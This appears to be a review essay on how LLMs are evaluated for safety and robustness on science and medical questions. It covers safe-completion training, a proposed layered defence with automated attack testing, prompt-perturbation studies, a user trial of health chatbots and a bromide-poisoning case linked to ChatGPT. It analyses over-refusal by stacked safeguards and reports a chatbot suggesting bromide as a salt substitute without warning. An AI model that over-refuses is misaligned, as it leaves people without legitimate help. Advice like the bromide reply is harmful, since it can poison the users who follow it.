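Some responses fall between an answer and a refusal. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (OpenAI, 2025) describes training a model to give the most helpful answer that is still safe, instead of training it to either comply fully or refuse. On 620 prompts related to biological risk, including harmless ones that only looked risky, this training matched the safety of ordinary refusal training and raised the helpfulness of safe answers by about half a point on the paper's scale. BioTIER would record many such responses as refusals, because its judges count a response as a refusal whenever it gives general information in place of what the user requested. This is the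 desired result when the request is harmful, but it counts against the model when the request is harmless.

### A layered defence still in development

In *Making LLMs Safer for Scientific Applications*, Chaturvedi, Bergerson and Mallick of Argonne National Laboratory, a US government research centre, propose protecting scientific AI systems with three layers of safeguards used together.

- A testing layer continually runs automated attacks against the system to find weaknesses.
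- An internal layer uses safety-trained models and protects the messages that the system's AI agents send one another.
- An external layer controls what enters and leaves the system.

A separate group of AI agents would write the test questions. One agent would supply the science and another the attack, while others would coordinate the work, improve the questions and remove duplicates. The aim is to produce tests suited to scientific work, which general safety benchmarks often overlook.

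There is no published evidence yet that the defence works. The team's preprint, *Toward Reliable, Safe, and Secure LLMs for Scientific Applications* (2026), presents the test generator as a conceptual framework, and Argonne National Laboratory says prototypes of both parts are still in development. Neither reports how often the defence blocks attacks or wrongly refuses requests.

Extra layers can stop more attacks but also increase over-refusal. Suppose the internal and external layers each wrongly block 5% of legitimate steps, independently of each other. About 10% of steps would then be blocked, and a five-step analysis would finish without interruption only about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰). A trial of the prototype would have to include complete research tasks to measure this effect, because single-question tests would show only the 10% failure rate for individual steps.

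## Evidence from real users and a case report

In most of the experiments so far, researchers or their programs wrote the edits, and real users may not type anything like them. The evidence on what users do type comes mostly from health questions, the nearest well-studied use of biology and chemistry. It applies only partly to other science questions, because patients often lack the technical vocabulary and want advice on what to do, whereas a chemist asking about a reaction knows the terms and can often check the answer.

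### Edits that imitate lay users

Zhao and Yang (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Robustness Under Domain-Specific Prompt Perturbations in Public Health Applications*, imitated two habits of lay users. In one version of each prompt, they put a false health claim before the question, with a note that the evidence doesn't support it. In the other, they replaced medical terms with everyday ones from a published vocabulary. They tested four small models at temperature zero on 100 questions about research abstracts (PubMedQA), 100 medical exam questions (MedQA) and 100 tweets to be classified by their attitude to COVID-19 vaccines.

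| Model | Clean accuracy | Drop with false claim | Drop with everyday terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 69.7% | 2.4 points | 1.7 points |
| Mistral, 7B | 57.7% | 12.4 points | 2.7 points |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 60.0% | 6.0 points | 1.3 points |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 66.0% | 8.0 points | 0.0 points |
| Average | 63.4% | 7.2 points | 1.4 points |

Zhao and Yang write that the confidence intervals with and without the false claim don't overlap, but in their table that is true only of Mistral. Overlapping intervals don't rule out a significant difference here, because each model answered the same 300 items both times. With the false claim, Qwen and GPT-4.1-nano each changed about 19.5% of their answers, roughly 58. Even if all 58 changes were between right and wrong, the net losses of 18 and 24 correct answers would be significant in McNemar's test (*p* ≈ 0.03 and 0.003). Llama's net loss of 7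 might not be significant.

The average drop of 7.2 points probably overstates the effect on science questions because it includes the tweets. Scores fell by an average of 12 points on the tweets, compared with 6 on PubMedQA and 3.5 on MedQA, and a model may have treated the false claim as part of the tweet it had to classify.

Many of the claims also had little to do with the question, because a program had paired them by shared words. For example, a question about survival after lung cancer surgery came with a claim about intensive care, and three of the four models changed their answer from "yes" to "maybe". The models seem to have been distracted by the claim rather than persuaded by it. The weak link between claims and questions may also explain why these claims did far less harm than the false biomedical passages described earlier, which argued directly for a wrong answer.

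Replacing technical terms with everyday ones did little harm on average, but this edit keeps every fact in the question. In one exam question about a patient with lupus and a blood clot, everyday names for the blood tests led two of the four models to a wrong answer, and a real patient might not have mentioned the tests at all.

Real users also don't supply answer options. According to *Green Shielding* (2026), hiding the options lowered accuracy by 22.2% on MedQA and by 3.9% on MedXpertQA, another set of medical exam questions. Part of the drop is unavoidable because hiding the options removes the chance of a lucky guess. Adding an urgent, anxious sentence or rewriting the case in the first person had smaller effects.

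### Typos and tone in patient messages

In *The Medium is the Message* (2025), Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues edited about 200 patient messages in nine ways. Some were Reddit posts asking doctors for advice, and the others were questions from cancer patients with case summaries that GPT-4 had written. Four models, all now obsolete, answered each version three times. One of them, the smaller of two Llama 3 models, then extracted each answer's advice on whether the patient should manage the problem at home, whether they should visit a clinician, and whether they should have a test or referral.

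Gourabathina and colleagues also reran the unchanged messages, a baseline that many other studies lack, and subtracted the changes that occurred in those reruns. The table shows the remaining changes in the advice on managing at home, in percentage points.

| Edit | Advice changed, either way | Changed to "manage at home" | Wrongly changed to "manage at home" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colourful language | 12.9 | 6.5 | 5.9 |
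| Uncertain language | 9.8 | 3.0 | 2.3 |
| Gender swapped | 7.8 | 5.2 | 5.1 |
| Gender removed | 7.4 | 3.1 | 3.3 |
| Typos | 7.0 | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| Exclamation marks | 6.8 | 3.5 | 3.1 |
| Extra spaces | 6.4 | 3.6 | 3.1 |
| All lower case | 6.0 | 5.2 | 4.6 |
| All capitals | 5.4 | 3.6 | 2.9 |

(The last column covers only the messages for which the researchers had a clinician's verdict, so it can exceed the one before it.)

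MIT News' *LLMs factor in unrelated information when recommending medical treatments* reports a 7 to 9 percent increase in advice to manage at home, but that range matches the changes in either direction. The paper gives the increase in home-care advice as about 5 points, and the simple average of the nine rows is 3.8. The increase wasn't significant for typos.

According to the paper, the models wrongly advised more patients to stay at home, but their overall accuracy hardly changed. They must therefore have wrongly advised fewer patients to seek care. The edits seem to have made the models less cautious rather than less accurate, which a single accuracy score would not show.

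Some of the edits resemble real messages more than others. The typo program inserted or replaced letters at a random 3% of positions, which turned "past few days" into "pastV feWw days". People more often swap two letters or hit a neighbouring key. Severe misspelling also made GPT-4o perform worse on thermodynamics questions, but neither result shows how ordinary typing errors affect models. The edit for uncertain language changed "I've developed a rash" to "I think I've developed a rash". The edited version is slightly weaker evidence of a rash, so a small change in the advice could be reasonable.

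In a second experiment, the models diagnosed 1,333 cases from exams and dermatology collections, with an AI system playing the patient in some formats. Seven of the edits lowered accuracy by an average of 7.6 points in multi-turn conversations and 7.5 points in ordinary written cases. These drops are almost the same, although the researchers write that conversation amplifies the problem.

### Whether people are steadier than models

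If doctors also changed their advice after such edits, the edits might carry real information. *The MedPerturb Dataset* (Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues, 2025) compared four older models with 36 medical students on 800 versions of clinical cases. It concludes that changes to gender and style affect models more than people.

Their main measure, mutual information, doesn't support that well. It measures how well the answer to the original case predicts the answer to the edited one. A model that never recommends home care, before or after the edit, would have zero mutual information because its answers don't vary, even though the edit changed none of them. The models in the study almost never recommended home care and almost always recommended tests, so they would have scored low on those two questions however steady they were. The share of recommendations that changed would be a fairer measure.

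The researchers did use that measure for another kind of edit, in which GPT-4 turned a case into a conversation or a summary of one. The students' recommendations changed about 20 points more than the models' did. After reading summaries, students recommended home care over 30% more often. Part of the students' variation is ordinary disagreement between them, because no student saw two versions of the same case. The summaries may also have left out important symptoms.

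### Models alone and people using them

All these edits start from a case someone has already written. Bean, Payne and colleagues instead asked members of the public to describe cases in their own words, in a randomised trial published in *Nature Medicine* in 2026. The University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026) describes the trial as the largest user study of language models that help the public with medical decisions.

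*Study: AI Chatbots Regularly Give Wrong Health Advice* (2026), a Reuters report published by Newsmax, describes a study with 1,298 British participants. Doctors wrote ten scenarios, ranging from a common cold to bleeding around the brain, and participants had to work out what might be wrong and what to do next. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R, and a control group used whatever they normally would, such as a web search. The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models.

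| Who answered | Identified a relevant condition | Chose the right next step |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, with the full scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

People who used a model did no better than the control group. Models alone outscored people using them by at least 60 points on identifying the condition, but by only about 12 on choosing the next step. Better communication could therefore improve identification of the condition much more than the choice of next step, on which the models did poorly even with all the facts.

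To name the right condition, a participant had to type the important details, get a good reply and pick out the right part of it. Modest losses at each step can add up to a large one. For example, if each step succeeded 70% of the time (an invented rate), all three would succeed only 34% of the time (0.7³).

Participants often left out information when they first described symptoms to the model. CNA's *Health advice from AI chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows*, a reprint of a New York Times article, describes a chat in which a participant mentioned severe stomach pains lasting an hour but not where they were or how often they came. The model suggested indigestion. The missing details would probably have led it to gallstones, the correct answer.

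Users appeared to be responsible for about half of the mistakes, according to CNA. The researchers inspected only about 30 chats in detail. If the estimate comes from those, the true share could easily be a third or two thirds.

The third step failed when participants misjudged the replies. According to the University of Oxford, the replies mixed good and bad recommendations, and users struggled to tell them apart. A model can therefore name the right condition, and the user may still choose the wrong one. A benchmark that grades only the model's text would count that reply as a success.

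The trial also produced something close to a natural paraphrase test. Two participants described a headache with a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. The model told the one who called it the "worst headache ever" to go to hospital, and the one who called it "terrible" to lie down in a dark room. The two messages don't mean quite the same, because "worst ever" is a stronger warning sign of bleeding around the brain. But a bad headache with those other symptoms needs urgent attention in either wording, so the second reply was wrong. One chat each is not enough to tell whether the adjective made the difference.

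Simulated users cannot adequately replace such trials. According to a summary in Nature Asia (2026), the researchers concluded that neither existing benchmarks nor simulated conversations predict the problems real users have. This weakens the case for using AI patients in the experiments on edited messages.

The trial is limited because participants described invented illnesses, and people may report their own symptoms differently. The models it tested are also obsolete. An OpenAI spokesperson told the New York Times that current ChatGPT models are about six times as likely to ask a follow-up question as the version in the trial. More questions should help fill in missing details, but the figure comes from OpenAI and doesn't show that users make better decisions.

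### A man who replaced his table salt

The detail missing from a question can be the user's reason for asking it. Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk describe such a case in *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), published in *Annals of Internal Medicine: Clinical Cases*. Bromism, or bromide poisoning, was common in the early twentieth century, when many over-the-counter medicines contained bromide.

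A 60-year-old man with no psychiatric history came to an emergency department because he believed his neighbour was poisoning him. Within a day he was hallucinating and tried to escape, and the doctors held him involuntarily. A blood test gave a falsely high chloride reading, because the usual test can register bromide as chloride. His bromide level was 1,700 mg per litre, more than 200 times the top of the normal range.

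As he recovered, he said he had read about the harms of table salt (sodium chloride). He found advice on cutting down sodium but none on chloride, so he decided to remove chloride from his diet. After consulting ChatGPT, he bought sodium bromide online and used it instead of table salt for three months. His psychosis improved during three weeks in hospital, and he was stable two weeks after he went home.

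The doctors didn't have access to his conversation. They think he used ChatGPT 3.5 or 4.0, based on the timing, so they asked version 3.5 what can replace chloride. The reply included bromide and a note that context matters, but no specific health warning and no question about why they wanted to know.

That reply is defensible as chemistry. Chloride and bromide ions have the same charge and form similar salts, and one can replace the other in some uses, but the right substitute depends on the purpose.

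| Purpose | Sensible answer to "What can replace sodium chloride?" |
|---|---|
| A salt-water disinfection system for a hot tub | Sodium bromide, if the system is designed for it |
| A laboratory solution that contains silver ions | Sodium nitrate, because chloride and bromide both form solids with silver |
| Seasoning food | Herbs or spices, but not sodium bromide, which is poisonous when it builds up in the body |

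Adding "in my food" to the question therefore changes the correct answer. A model that answered "bromide" to every paraphrase would have a flip rate of zero and could still harm someone who left out the purpose. A better reply would ask about the purpose or add that sodium bromide is unsafe to eat.

This case shows that such harm is possible, but not how often it happens. Nobody knows how many people asked similar questions and came to no harm, and doctors are much more likely to publish a case of psychosis than an uneventful conversation. The chatbot's part in this case is also uncertain, because the man may have stated his purpose or ignored a warning. The doctors' own query shows only that one old model could reply without a specific warning. Asking current models the same question many times, with and without stating the purpose, would show how often they now warn the user or ask for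 the missing context.

### What scientists type

Logs and surveys of scientists' own prompts would be more direct evidence for chemistry, biology and physics, but the evidence examined here does not include them or any user trials newer than the one by Bean and colleagues.

Everyday words for technical terms are probably a smaller problem among scientists than among patients, but omissions may be just as much of a problem. A chemist who has worked with one solvent all week may forget to name it, and a physicist may assume a gas is ideal without saying so. Scientists may be better than patients at spotting a bad reply, though less so outside their own field.

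A version of the medical trial could test this. Researchers would give chemists a written problem, ask them to put it to a model in their own words, and keep every message. They would then run three sets of prompts many times: the chemists' messages unchanged, the same messages with the missing facts restored, and the original written problem. The difference in results between the first two sets would show the effect of the omissions, and the difference between the last two would show the effect of the chemists' wording. Comparing the model's replies with the chemists' final answers would show how much correct information the chemists lost, and how many errors they corrected, when reading the replies.
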